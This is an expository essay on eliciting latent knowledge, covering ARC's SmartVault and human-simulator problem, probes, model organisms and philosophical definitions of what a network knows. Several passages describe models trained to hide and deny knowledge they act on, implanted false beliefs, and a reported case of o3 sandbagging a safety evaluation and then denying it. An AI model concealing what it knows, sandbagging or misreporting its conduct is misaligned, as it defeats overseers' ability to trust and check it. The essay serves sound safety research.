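# Defining what a trained model knows for the purpose of eliciting latent knowledge

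## The problem of eliciting latent knowledge and why it needs a meaning for "know"

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a trained AI model to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed the problem under that name in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which researches how to make powerful AI systems do what people want. They worried that a capable model might learn facts that would change people's minds about a plan, and that nothing in ordinary training would get it to report those facts. The problem is hard to state without the word "know", and researchers have no agreed account of what it means for a trained network to know something.

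### Weights, activations and probes

The models are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions that turn an input, such as text or camera footage, into an output through many layers of arithmetic. Weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular input, so a language model produces new activations for every sentence it reads. Anyone with full access to the model can look at all of these numbers, but they aren't labeled. A developer who wants to find out whether a network has registered a burglary can print out millions of activations and still have no label showing which of them, if any, represent the burglary.

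One way round this is to use a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a property off a model's activations. They run the model on labelled examples, record the activations h at some layer, and fit a simple function, often of the form ŷ = g(Wh + b), where W and b are learned numbers and g turns the raw score into a prediction. High accuracy shows that the property is decodable, which means an outside procedure can recover it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that this does not show that the model uses the property, since activations can carry information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

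*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probing as originally a diagnostic for what is linearly decodable from a frozen model. Developers now also run probes as live monitors for misuse. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) attributes their appeal to how little extra compute they need, since a probe reuses activations that the model computes anyway. A probe may decode information that the model doesn't use, which may not matter much for a misuse alarm but could determine whether a claim about what the model knows is true.

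### The vault and the diamond

Christiano and colleagues set their problem in the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond. It has so many sensors and actuators that no person could work out how to operate them all against a clever thief, so an AI system does it. The core of that system is the predictor, the trained model whose knowledge people will want to elicit. The predictor takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People rate samples of predicted footage, another model learns to predict their ratings, and a search procedure looks through many action sequences for one whose predicted footage would rate well.

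The weak point is that people rate only the footage. Some action sequences end with a fake on the pedestal, or with a camera that no longer shows the room. The footage still looks fine in those cases, so the search does not favor sequences that keep the real diamond in place. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to rely on them, partly because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat any set of sensors, and partly because they disliked installing ever more sensors to protect the diamond from its own security system.

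The predictor seems to have the missing information. It correctly forecast the footage through a complicated chain of events, including the moment when the camera stopped showing the room, and it is hard to see how it could have done so without in some sense knowing about the tampering. If people could ask it whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, they could reject the plan on a "no" without understanding how the theft worked.

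### Two reporters with the same training record

Christiano and colleagues make asking possible by adding a reporter, a second output branch that shares the predictor's internal computation. Developers train it to answer questions in plain language. This training requires correct answers, which people can supply only when they can tell what happened. One source of such cases is a weak AI running the vault, because its attempts at tampering are clumsy enough for anyone to spot. Christiano and colleagues hope that a reporter trained on these easy cases will keep answering correctly in the hard ones.

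Two very different reporters would do perfectly on the easy cases. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" (2021) supposes that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a web of variables linked by probabilities, and that people reason with a different one. The direct translator takes what the predictor has worked out about its own variables and converts it into the human ones. If the predictor tracks what sits at every point in space, while the human thinks in terms of "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country", the direct translator finds the diamond's coordinates and reports which of the human options they fall under. The human simulator ignores nearly everything the predictor has worked out. It uses only the footage and the list of actions, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

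As long as people judge correctly, the two reporters give the same answers and get the same scores, so training on those judgments gives neither an advantage. When a plan fools people, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator answers that it is there. If the training labels contain such mistakes, the human simulator scores higher than the direct translator because it reproduces them.

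Better labels solve only part of the problem. Christiano and colleagues consider having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then write the labels, since the operator knows which trick they used. This would catch a reporter that imitates an ordinary onlooker, but not one that reasons as well as possible with human concepts and checks for every trick a human operator might have thought of. Such a reporter would still miss an attack that relies on physics no human understands. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) renames the human simulator the "evaluation simulator", because the evaluator need not be a person, and proves that faultless feedback during training does not by itself rule it out.

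The same difficulty applies to probes. A probe is in effect a small reporter, and if people supply its labels, a probe that seems to detect whether the diamond is there may instead detect whether a person would think it is there. When ARC announced the 2021 work, it described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

### The success condition

Christiano and colleagues describe what would count as solving the problem in an appendix headed "Self-contained problem statement". They start from a model that somebody would have trained anyway, and ask for a modified version that can also answer questions in natural language. The modified model must need similar resources to train and similar time to run. When nobody asks it anything, it must do its original job about as well as before. When someone asks a question, it must give an answer "which it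 does not unambiguously 'know' is worse than another answer".

A clock and a test set are enough to check the running time and performance on the original job, but checking the condition on answers also requires a meaning for "know". If the condition simply forbade any answer that is worse than another, it would require the truth on every question, and a perfectly good reporter would fail whenever the predictor itself was wrong. If it forbade answers that a human judge would find worse, the human simulator would pass. The direct translator differs from the human simulator because it reports what the predictor itself takes to be true, and "know" is the only word in the condition that refers to that.

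Leaving "know" vague does not work in every case, because reasonable readings of the word can lead to opposite conclusions about the same network. Suppose a probe can recover the theft from the predictor's activations almost perfectly, but nothing later in the network depends on that information, so erasing it would not change the predicted footage. The reporter answers that the diamond is in place. The reporter has failed if knowing means having the information in recoverable form, but not if knowing means using it, because then the predictor did not know about the theft.

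Christiano and colleagues say they have no formal definition of "know". They offer seven informal criteria for recognising clear cases, but admit that they do not know how to test the criteria in an arbitrary situation. The lack of a definition is easy to overlook when the predictor is a Bayes net, because the variables are labelled and one can read off the predictor's beliefs about each. Christiano and colleagues expect a real predictor to be much messier, with heuristics, bits of deduction and perhaps algorithms nobody has thought of, so it is not obvious where in the network one would look for its beliefs.

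### Latent for whom?

"Latent" also needs a definition. Friedl and colleagues point out that the 2021 report never specifies whose latents it means. They take the word to mean hidden from whoever is asking. In their main example, a model answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Nobody measures sunshine, so it is latent for the developers and for the model, although the model may be able to infer it. Something can also be latent for people who have all the data. For example, a drone might stream its laser-scanner readings to a human operator who sees every point but cannot make out the shapes of the scanned objects.

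In machine learning, "latent" more often refers to the inside of a model. Christiano and colleagues also use it this way in an appendix on generative models. There, the predictor encodes its predictions as a list of numbers, z, which they call its latent space, and the reporter answers questions by reading z. In this sense, latent knowledge is knowledge that the model has but does not state.

Either sense can apply without the other. If the weather model states unprompted that the sun was shining, it reports something hidden from the developers but leaves nothing unstated. Conversely, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained a model to answer as though the user were female while denying any idea of the user's gender. The user presumably knows her own gender, so the fact is not hidden from her, but the model does not state it.

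Latent knowledge is what a model knows but does not state in its ordinary output, so identifying it requires a definition of what the model knows. We can tell whether a fact is hidden from a person without examining the model's internals, because that depends on the person's evidence and skill.

### What a definition has to do

A definition of "know" that could complete ARC's success condition should meet four requirements: it should not count a rock as knowing anything, it should count a model as knowing what it acts on even if the model hides it, it should allow for error, and it should be testable on a real network.

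Flint (2021), in the philosophical alignment work *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, imagines a rock orbiting the Earth. Light reflected from the planet leaves microscopic traces on the rock, which comes to carry an enormous amount of information about human affairs. Flint denies that this is knowledge, though one of his readers was willing to say that the rock does know. For the purposes of ELK, Flint seems right. If traces were enough, the predictor would know everything its camera footage held any clue to, however faint or scrambled, and it would count as concealing things it had simply failed to work out.

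A definition strict enough to exclude the rock may also exclude the models ELK is about, which hide information they act on. Cywiński and colleagues built such a model by fine-tuning a language model on 500 first-person questions, on topics such as health, where the right answer depends on the user's gender. They also trained it on examples that taught it to deny knowing the gender. On new two-option questions of this kind, the original model scored near chance. The fine-tuned model did about as well as the original did when told the user's gender, so it was clearly using the gender to answer. When asked directly for the user's gender, it said it had no such information. They also cite a less artificial case, in which OpenAI's model o3 deliberately underperformed on a fictional safety evaluation and then denied having done so.

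A definition that equates what a model knows with what it says when asked gets these cases wrong. Flint likewise argues that questioning deceptive systems through their normal outputs will not work in general, so he wants a definition based on the mechanism. Outputs can still be evidence of what a model knows, but its denial should not be treated as conclusive. One of the techniques that worked best for Cywiński and colleagues was to start the model's reply with words like "My secret is:" and let it continue, which requires no access to the internals.

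The definition of "know" should permit error, even though in everyday English nobody can know a falsehood, because a reporter can only pass on what the predictor has, and the predictor will sometimes be wrong. Christiano and colleagues note that a human operator may find a trick that fools the AI as well, in which case even the direct translator gives the wrong answer. Friedl and colleagues give the example of two football referees. One relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time and makes a bad call on the day they are wrong. The other wrongly believes that his linesmen have taken bribes, so he overrules an accurate report. Both referees are mistaken but say what they think. A definition that counted only truths as knowledge would not specify what an honest reporter should say in such cases, and it would leave no way to tell a mistake from a lie.

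The demand for testability goes beyond what Flint asked for. He wanted necessary and sufficient conditions, stated at the level of physics and without assuming that the system contains an agent or a computer, and he explicitly set aside practical means of detection. That is reasonable for someone asking what knowledge is, but a developer working on ELK also has to find out whether a particular reporter meets the success condition. The definition therefore has to be stated in terms of things people can measure in a network, such as its weights, activations, outputs and the effects of changing them, and the measurement has to be able to come out negative. Models with planted secrets can be used to test a definition. For example, a definition is wrong if it implies that the fine-tuned gender model does not know the user's gender, or that the original model does. Planted secrets can also be too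 easy to find, because a small, narrow training set can leave artificial marks in the activations that make methods for reading a model's internals look better than they are. Cywiński and colleagues therefore mixed in more than ten times as much unrelated chat data during training.

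## Working from clear cases without a definition

ARC worked on ELK without a definition of knowledge. In an appendix headed "What does 'knowledge' mean?", Christiano and colleagues write that they don't expect a formal definition of the problem until somebody solves it, and that until then human judgment is the ultimate arbiter. They call this unsatisfying, and Christiano has admitted that the problem is not well defined. But they think useful work is possible because every approach to ELK they know of fails in some case where nobody would dispute what the model knew.

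The policy suits ARC's research method, a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and the breaker describes a possible predictor and a bad reporter that this training might produce. The human simulator came out of a round like this. The breaker needs only one case in which the predictor plainly knew the diamond was gone and the reporter said it was there, so winning doesn't require a general account of knowledge. Christiano and colleagues expect arguments about what a model "really knows" to begin only once approaches are good enough to make the answer debatable, and they would count reaching that point as significant progress.

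### Seven signs that the predictor knew

Suppose a plan has replaced the diamond with a fake, and the reporter wrongly says "yes" when asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. To help the breaker, Christiano and colleagues list seven features that together make such a case a convincing counterexample.

1. The question is about something in the outside world, and its meaning is plain both here and in the relevant training examples. The whereabouts of a diamond qualify.
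2. The two answers are far apart. "On the pedestal" and "in a robber's pack" qualify. Two estimates of the diamond's position that differ by less than the measurement error don't.
3. The thing in question has observable effects that people roughly understand. People know that a working camera pointed at a diamond shows a diamond. They don't have to understand everything else that can affect the picture, such as the thief's equipment.
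4. The AI understands how people use the relevant words. It can predict what they would say about diamonds, including in hypothetical cases, and it would answer correctly wherever people could work out the truth and training rewarded a correct answer. The reporter therefore can't have misunderstood the question.
5. The fact matters to the predictor's original job. Training works by reducing the predictor's loss, a score for its errors, and the footage it should predict depends in general on where the diamond is.
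6. Some feature of the predictor's computation reliably tracks the diamond, and the predictor gets a lower loss because of it. In principle, researchers can test this by altering the feature and watching the output.
7. The same feature helped on this occasion. The predicted footage fits what really happened, with the diamond gone, much better than it would fit a counterfactual in which the diamond stayed.

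The requirements about loss and computation exclude Flint's orbiting rock, which carries traces of human affairs but doesn't use them. They also depend on more than the reporter's answers, so a model can still count as knowing something that the reporter denies.

The requirement that the feature helped on this occasion is awkward to apply when a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake. If the counterfactual puts the real diamond back and changes nothing else, the camera shows the same thing, so the prediction is equally good in both worlds. The predictor then fails the requirement even if it traced every step of the theft. If, in the counterfactual, the diamond stayed because guards caught the thief in front of the camera, the footage would show the arrest, and the predictor meets the requirement. Christiano and colleagues ask only for "some kind of counterfactual", so the verdict may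 depend on which one the judge chooses.

This doesn't undermine the list, because they offer it as strong evidence, not as a set of necessary conditions. A predictor may lack one of the features and still know about the theft, so a builder can't defend a reporter just by showing that the predictor lacks one. They also accept that the features may not be sufficient, since a breaker might construct a case with all seven in which, intuitively, the model still didn't know about the theft. The builder would then have to argue that it didn't know, and someone would still have to judge the result.

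### Narrow questions and their border cases

A failure is clear only if the question is clear too. Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to "narrow elicitation", getting answers to questions that people already understand and that would have an unambiguous answer for anyone who knew what was going on. In the discussion below ARC's announcement, Cotra explained that the thief may use technology that people can't understand, as long as they can understand that the diamond has left the room. If important events lie entirely outside human concepts, ARC accepts the AI attributing them to chance.

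Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that narrow answers are enough for safety. If AI systems keep people safe and give them time to grow wiser, people can leave the hard questions to their future selves. They also think something has already gone wrong if it has become unclear whether people are alive, healthy and happy.

They mostly want a reporter to give the right reason why things look normal. A room can look normal on camera because nobody has touched it, or because somebody worked hard to make it look that way. They use this distinction to handle several borderline cases.

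Suppose an AI represents the world as constantly changing physical fields, and someone asks it whether a chair is the same one they sat on a minute ago. The AI should say "yes", because people explain the chair's unchanged appearance by saying it is the same chair. If someone has swapped the chair for an identical one, the AI must not say that nothing happened to the chair. If someone has replaced it one tiny piece at a time, people can disagree about whether it is the "same" chair, but "nothing happened" is still plainly false.

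Miasma, the bad air that people once blamed for disease, is a harder case because the human theory is wrong. Suppose the AI knows that viruses cause flu while its overseers believe in miasma. If ten guests fall ill after a party, Christiano and colleagues would like the AI to say that miasma was present, because people use the word for a pattern that has a real cause. If a bioterrorist obtained the guest list and poisoned everyone on it, the AI shouldn't blame miasma, even though its overseers might. Christiano and colleagues regard the details as a philosophical problem and say they would never accept a miasma case as a compelling counterexample.

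In the last case, people ask an AI to make a strawberry from scratch. The reporter needn't settle whether the result is a strawberry, since it is unclear which arrangements of atoms count. But it should still report whether someone picked the fruit from a plant or an alien process assembled it. If it is unclear whether the plant counts as a strawberry plant, people can ask where that plant came from, and repeat the question until they reach a plant that existed before the AI did anything strange.

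This way of asking works well for the chair and the strawberry, because people have a good explanation of how such things normally come about, but less well for miasma, where they lack one. Charlie Steiner worried about this sort of gap in a comment on ARC's announcement. He didn't object to eliciting knowledge for a set of judgments that people are competent to make, but he distrusted a method that assumes they are competent everywhere until something goes wrong.

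Narrowing the question can settle what the true answer is without settling whether the predictor knew it. The AI that tracks only fields "ought to" say that the chair is the same, but someone still has to decide whether tracking fields amounts to knowing about chairs.

### Planting the knowledge on purpose

In a thought experiment, the breaker can say what the predictor knows because the breaker invented the predictor. Experimenters try to get the same advantage by training a fact or a habit into a real model, which they call a model organism.

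*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early set of clear cases for ELK. They assembled 12 datasets of two-option questions, each with correct answers and a second set of systematically wrong ones, and fine-tuned eight language models on each dataset separately. Each of the 96 resulting "quirky" models learned to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and wrongly when the name Bob did. Bob's mistakes follow rules. For example, he accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, and he judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another by checking whether the second contains a word like "not" or "never".

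The researchers trained probes only on Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. This reproduces the ambiguity that made the two reporters indistinguishable in the vault. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to read either one. Testing the probe on Bob's prompts, where the two can differ, shows which one it learned.

They scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true item above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They then worked out how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful behaviour a probe closed:

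recovered share = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score of a probe trained to give Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is the score of one trained to give correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. It was an ordinary linear classifier comparing the activations when the prompt ended in one answer with those when it ended in the other. In the test closest to ELK, which used only Alice's easiest quarter of questions for training and Bob's hardest quarter for testing, the best method recovered 75%.

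Mallen and colleagues also tried flagging untrustworthy answers instead of recovering the right ones. They recorded how probes at every layer responded to Alice's easy questions and treated any unusual pattern as a warning. The best versions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95.

The probes were sensitive to details of the setup. On later layers they sometimes followed the model's output instead of the truth. One method learns without labels by looking for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite scores. It recovered 54% of the gap when it learned from Alice's easy questions but only 15% when it learned from all the data, which is how its designers meant people to use it. In one model, varying the wording of the prompts cut that method's recovery from 67% to zero. Fine-tuning all the weights, instead of a small add-on to them,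 lowered the best method's recovery from 76% to 69%.

It is also debatable whether the model knows the right answer while it is answering as Bob. Bob's rule for addition arguably requires it to work out the correct sum and then change a digit, while his rule for implication only requires it to look for negation words. Yet on the hard questions, the best probe recovered 81% of the gap for addition and 86% for implication. The correct answer is about as decodable when Bob's rule doesn't require it, so we can't conclude from these numbers that the model uses the truth when it answers as Bob.

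Cywiński and colleagues tested directly whether their models used the knowledge they hid. Besides the model that hides the user's gender, they built two other families of models with secrets. In one, they trained a model on 300 conversations to give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", that appeared nowhere in its training data or prompts. In the other, they trained a model to follow instructions written in a simple code without revealing what the instructions meant. All of these models, including the gender model, did about as well on tasks that required the secret as the original models did when the secret was in the prompt.

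A smaller language model then acted as auditor and tried to guess the secrets. It succeeded more than 90% of the time with the gender and coded-instruction models when it could write the start of their replies or have them write the user's next message. Tools that read the activations helped less. Cywiński and colleagues suggest this is because a model can refuse a direct question without any computation that involves the secret, so on many runs the activations may contain nothing about it.

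Later test beds have stricter requirements for the model organism. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) want the model to withhold answers only where its overseer would also fail, to keep withholding them under elicitation, and to retain the knowledge. Without the last requirement, nobody could tell whether the model was withholding the knowledge or had lost it.

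### Does planted knowledge resemble the natural kind?

Planting knowledge can make it unnaturally easy to find. Tools that read activations looked unrealistically good on the secret-word models before Cywiński and colleagues added unrelated chat to the training data. They also warn that secrets learned over long, multi-stage training may be spread more widely through the network than secrets learned in a single round of fine-tuning.

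Planting knowledge can also damage the model and so make the knowledge harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes a publicly released model that was trained to give one-word decisions and produced no explanation when an auditor asked for one. The paper also reports results for a tool that reads a model's next-word guesses from its middle layers. Across 19 models with planted quirks, the tool recovered the quirk better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. This is only a correlation in a small sample. But if it holds up, an elicitation method could fail a test because of how the test model was built, and the same method could look excellent on a model built differently.

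Researchers who plant a fact in a model also need to check whether it took hold. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared implanted facts with those a model learns in ordinary training by testing whether the model applies a fact in related tasks, defends it under challenge and represents it internally as it represents truths. Their most successful method fine-tuned models on tens of thousands of invented documents that treat the fact as true. It often worked for plausible claims, such as a believable invented news event, but was less reliable for absurd ones. A model that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated it, so it is hard to say what that model believed about gravity.

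Slocum and colleagues also trained probes specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. The probes caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. The researchers point out that this is weaker evidence that the model disbelieves the falsehoods than it seems, because their invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probes may have picked up on traces of that.

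This matters because the right answer in a test bed is supposed to be known in advance. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, had hoped to plant a belief in a model and then assume the model held it. They concluded that they couldn't, because checking whether the belief took hold requires the same methods as finding out what an untouched model believes. Training the model to hide the belief makes checking harder, since it removes some of the behaviour one would check. They see more promise in beliefs that continue to affect what the model does, as in the model that hides the user's gender. That seems right, though using only such beliefs limits the test to knowledge the model acts on.

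An alternative is to find models that already conceal something. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) used Chinese models whose developers had trained them to censor politically sensitive topics. These models sometimes answer truthfully anyway, which suggests that they have the facts. Over ten attempts at each of 90 questions, one model gave 26% of the relevant facts. After fine-tuning on honesty examples, it gave 73%. The examples had nothing to do with the censored topics, so the model must already have had those facts. Getting the model to write the user's next message failed here, although it had worked well on two of the models purpose-built to keep secrets.

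That is a good reason not to rely on planted secrets alone. But the natural test bed lacks the main advantage of planting, which is knowing what the model was taught. Casademunt and colleagues took their list of facts from a different, uncensored model and checked it, so we know the facts are true but not whether the censored model knows them. If the censored model never states a fact, it may be hiding it or may never have learned it.

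### Who decides when failures stop being clear

ARC expected disputes about what a model really knows to arise only once approaches to ELK had become good, but they arose earlier with real models. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, and then found it very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think it more likely that the instructions had changed what Gemini believed about itself than that it was lying, though someone testing a lie detector might label its answers as lies. A similar doubt applies to the quirky models, since a model trained to give wrong answers when it sees a cue may "know" that its answer is false, or may have learned that the cue changes which answer is right.

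Smith and colleagues take a system to have a belief to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. This often works with animals, because observers have a fair idea of what an animal wants and can infer what it believes from what it does. A language model's goals are uncertain too, and a model that only converses takes no separate actions that could contradict its words. Several sets of beliefs and goals may then predict the same behaviour equally well. Smith and colleagues allow that in the worst case there may be no fact about which set the model has, so human judges could disagree without any of them being mistaken. Smith and colleagues suggest studying models that act, such as coding agents, because their actions can contradict what they say.

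Working from clear cases is much better for rejecting proposals than for approving them. One undisputed failure is enough to reject a training method, even if the word "know" remains vague. But Christiano and colleagues also suggest that a method with no unambiguous failures may be good enough for deploying powerful AI safely, which is a much bigger step. Judges might find no clear failures because the reporter tells them everything the predictor knows, or because they can no longer work out what the predictor knows. ARC conceded part of this in the comments on its announcement, saying that it would seem important to firm up the concepts if the only remaining counterexamples were border cases, and that precise definitions might help solve the problem even before then.

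## Physical definitions: resemblance, information and action

Flint looked for the missing definition in physics. His series *The accumulation of knowledge* (2021) describes a sealed shipping container with animals, plants and computers moving about inside. Someone points to one region and claims that knowledge is accumulating there. Flint wanted to know what physical fact would make that claim true, even for an observer who can't tell which parts are computers or what codes they use.

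His example of why this matters is a robot vacuum cleaner that turns out to have built up detailed knowledge of the people in the house. He considered four definitions and found counterexamples to all of them.

### Resemblance

On the simplest definition, knowledge accumulates in a region when something there comes to look more like the world around it. For example, as the crew of an old sailing ship draw a chart, its lines match the coast more closely. Flint measures this kind of match by comparing the brightness of points on a map with that of the corresponding points on the ground and checking whether one predicts the other. A similar test for figurines on a table in a military planning room checks whether their positions correspond to the coordinates of real cities.

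The definition fails if the crew keep their chart as a computer file. The file still depends on the shape of the coast, but the layout of the memory cells doesn't follow that shape, so comparing a single snapshot of the computer with the coast probably wouldn't reveal the match. Activations have the same problem, because a predictor can keep track of a diamond without any part of the network looking like a diamond in a room.

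### Mutual information

Mutual information doesn't depend on resemblance. It measures how many bits learning one variable tells you, on average, about another, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. The entropy of a variable, H, is roughly the average number of such questions it takes to find out its value. Mutual information is then

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

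where H(X, Y) is the entropy of the two taken together. If X and Y have nothing to do with each other, finding out both takes as many questions as finding out each separately, and the mutual information is zero.

Suppose an object in the container lies in one of eight equally likely places. Three yes-or-no questions are enough to find it, because 2³ = 8, so H(X) = 3. A computer with a camera searches for the object and writes its place into memory, M. While the memory is blank, H(M) = 0 and I(X; M) = 3 + 0 − 3 = 0. After the search, H(M) = 3, but three questions are still enough to identify both X and M because each determines the other, so I(X; M) = 3 + 3 − 3 = 3. If the camera could only show which half of the container the object was in, M would have two possible values, and I(X; M) would be 3 + 1 − 3 = 1 bit.

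These calculations need probabilities, which a single snapshot can't provide. Flint therefore imagines setting up the container many times with the object in different places and recording the computer's state each time. The computer can use any code, as long as different places leave different patterns in its memory. Mutual information can therefore handle the computer file, which was a problem for resemblance.

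Unfortunately, this definition also attributes knowledge to the computer's case. Light from the object falls on the camera and on every other surface facing the object. Each photon may excite an electron or break a chemical bond, so the microscopic state of the case may come to depend on where the object is. If the eight places leave eight distinguishable patterns of marks, the case gains three bits, as the memory does. By this definition, it then knows as much about the object's position as the computer does, which is the same problem as with the orbiting rock.

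Self-knowledge causes a different problem. A computer that uses an electron microscope to build a circuit diagram of its own processor is clearly learning something. But the mutual information between any variable and itself is H(X) + H(X) − H(X) = H(X), the maximum possible, so by this measure the computer knew everything about itself before it switched the microscope on, and a rock has perfect self-knowledge too. Comparing the computer with the whole container doesn't help, because the container includes the computer.

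One of Flint's readers asked whether we could instead say that part of the computer is gaining knowledge of the whole. The mutual information between the memory and the processor would then rise as the diagram took shape. But this requires knowing which part is the memory, and Flint wanted a definition that doesn't depend on identifying it. He concluded that a region must gain information to gain knowledge, but that gaining information isn't enough, because mutual information doesn't measure whether the information is useful or accessible.

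### Fixing the level of description

Some readers thought Flint had given up on mutual information too early. In the comments on Flint's opening post, duck_master argued that mutual information is basically the right definition of knowledge, but that what an object knows depends on the level of description. In this view, the rock does know about human affairs when described as a quantum object, because someone who examined it for long enough could work them out, but when described as an everyday object it holds only coarser information, such as roughly what it is made of and where its largest fractures are.

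On this view, the computer's case has three bits of information about the object when we describe the case in terms of electrons, but none when we describe it by its shape and colour. The memory still has three bits when we describe it as ones and zeros. Another reader's comment suggests a reason to prefer the coarser description. Moving the ship a couple of atoms to the left would not change the chart the crew draws, but moving the rock that far would change the traces it picks up.

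Flint accepted that one could extract information about people from the rock, but he wanted information that was also "action-ready". duck_master then proposed that knowledge is actionable when its representation is simple enough for an agent to use easily. Flint doubted that simplicity was enough. Marks on a piece of wood that record the moon's path over many nights are very simple, but a textbook on Newtonian mechanics helps people act in a way that the marks don't, even if the textbook is a complicated computer file.

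Vikrant Varma, a research engineer at DeepMind, questioned whether the computer's case gains the information in the first place. He compared the marks on it to a message encrypted with a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message. Write the object's place as three binary digits, A = 101, and let the key be B = 011. The operation ⊕ gives 0 where two digits agree and 1 where they differ, so the encrypted message is C = A ⊕ B = 110. If all eight keys are equally likely, 110 could equally well have come from any of the eight places. Learning C therefore tells us nothing about A:

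I(A; C) = 3 + 3 − 6 = 0

Someone who also has B can reverse the operation and recover all three bits. In Varma's comparison, everything else that interacts with the photons acts as the key, and an observer who is uncertain about those things can't learn the object's position from the marks. He agreed that a more certain observer would see the marks as accumulating knowledge, and gave photographic film as an example.

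This probably reduces the information in the case but doesn't eliminate it. A one-time pad hides everything because its key is perfectly random, whereas ordinary noise might leave each atom's state slightly correlated with the object's location. If the noise is mostly independent from atom to atom, these slight correlations could add up to nearly three bits over the whole case.

The reply also makes knowledge depend on what the observer is uncertain about, which is awkward for ELK. A network could store C in one layer and B in another. Neither layer alone would carry information about the object, but together they would carry all of it. A developer's failure to combine them wouldn't show that the network lacked the knowledge.

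### Digital states and the data recorder

In his third definition, Flint tries to find the right level of description in the system itself. He groups the system's physical configurations so that the current group is enough to predict the next one, and he calls such a grouping a digital abstraction layer. For example, the electrons in a computer's memory cell can be arranged in many ways, but each arrangement falls into either a "high" or a "low" state. Someone who knows the states of all the cells and registers can predict the computer's next step without knowing about individual electrons.

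Most groupings don't have this property. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to fixed rules. If we record only whether each row has an odd or even number of live cells, we generally can't predict whether those numbers will be odd or even at the next step.

Knowledge is now the mutual information between these high-level states in a region and the detailed physical configuration of the whole system. This excludes the photon marks on the case, because they aren't part of a digital layer. It also handles self-knowledge better. As the computer draws its circuit diagram, its ones and zeros come to carry more information about its physical structure, whereas a rock has no ones and zeros that could carry such information.

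The counterexample is a computer that just records everything its camera sees. It has at least as much mutual information with its surroundings as a computer that uses the same footage to build a model of them. Keeping the model and deleting the footage can only lower the total or leave it unchanged. This follows from a general result called the data processing inequality. If a model M is computed from footage V and nothing else, then

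I(M; world) ≤ I(V; world)

Flint finds this strange as an account of knowledge. He would be mildly concerned to learn that his robot vacuum stored its recordings, and much more concerned if it had used them to build sophisticated models of human psychology.

The inequality is an even bigger problem in the SmartVault. Once the weights are fixed, the predictor computes its activations from the footage so far and the proposed actions, so the activations can't contain more information about the theft than those inputs do. The human overseers can look at the same inputs, so the predictor has no advantage over them in mutual information, even if it has inferred something they couldn't.

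### Dretske on belief caused by information

The philosopher Fred Dretske thought that recognising anything requires discarding information. His *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983) gives the example of a computer that identifies the letter A. To treat different A's as the same letter, it has to ignore their size, orientation and colour. If it only passed on everything it received, it would be a "sophisticated transducer", a device that converts signals without recognising anything in them. On this account, the data recorder has more information than the model builder because it hasn't done the discarding that recognition requires.

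People also take in more information than they recognise. If you glance around a well-lit room with 28 people in it, what you see contains the information that there are 28, but you don't believe there are 28, because you didn't count.

Dretske doesn't use mutual information as his definition of information. It is an average over everything that might have happened, so it measures how much a signal tells us but not what the signal tells us. There is no meaningful average, he points out, of the news that his grandmother had a stroke and the news that his daughter is getting married. He defines the content of a single signal instead. A signal r carries the information that s is F when

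P(s is F | r, k) = 1, although P(s is F | k) < 1

where k is whatever the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if, given the reading, there is certain to be some.

Dretske has several reasons for requiring certainty. Suppose the threshold were 0.9. Two independent facts with a probability of 0.91 each would count as information, but the claim that both are true would not, since its probability is only about 0.83. Information could also disappear along a chain of messages, even though each link met the threshold.

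Dretske defines knowledge as belief caused by information. In his example, a friend has agreed to knock three times, pause, and knock three times again. If you believe your friend has arrived because you heard that pattern, you know it, but if any knock would have convinced you, you don't know it, even if your friend used the agreed pattern. The knocking carried the information in both cases, but the information caused your belief only in the first.

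Dretske's account handles the counterexamples to mutual information well, because the rock and the computer's case carry information but have no beliefs for it to cause. Dretske also agrees with Flint that information exists whether or not anyone knows how to extract it. But because the account defines knowledge in terms of belief, we would still have to find out which of a network's internal states are beliefs.

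Dretske identifies beliefs with internal structures that, during learning, acquire the job of carrying particular information. A belief is false when the structure fails to do that job. This account fits trained networks fairly well, since training can favour features that track useful facts, but a developer would still need a way to identify those features.

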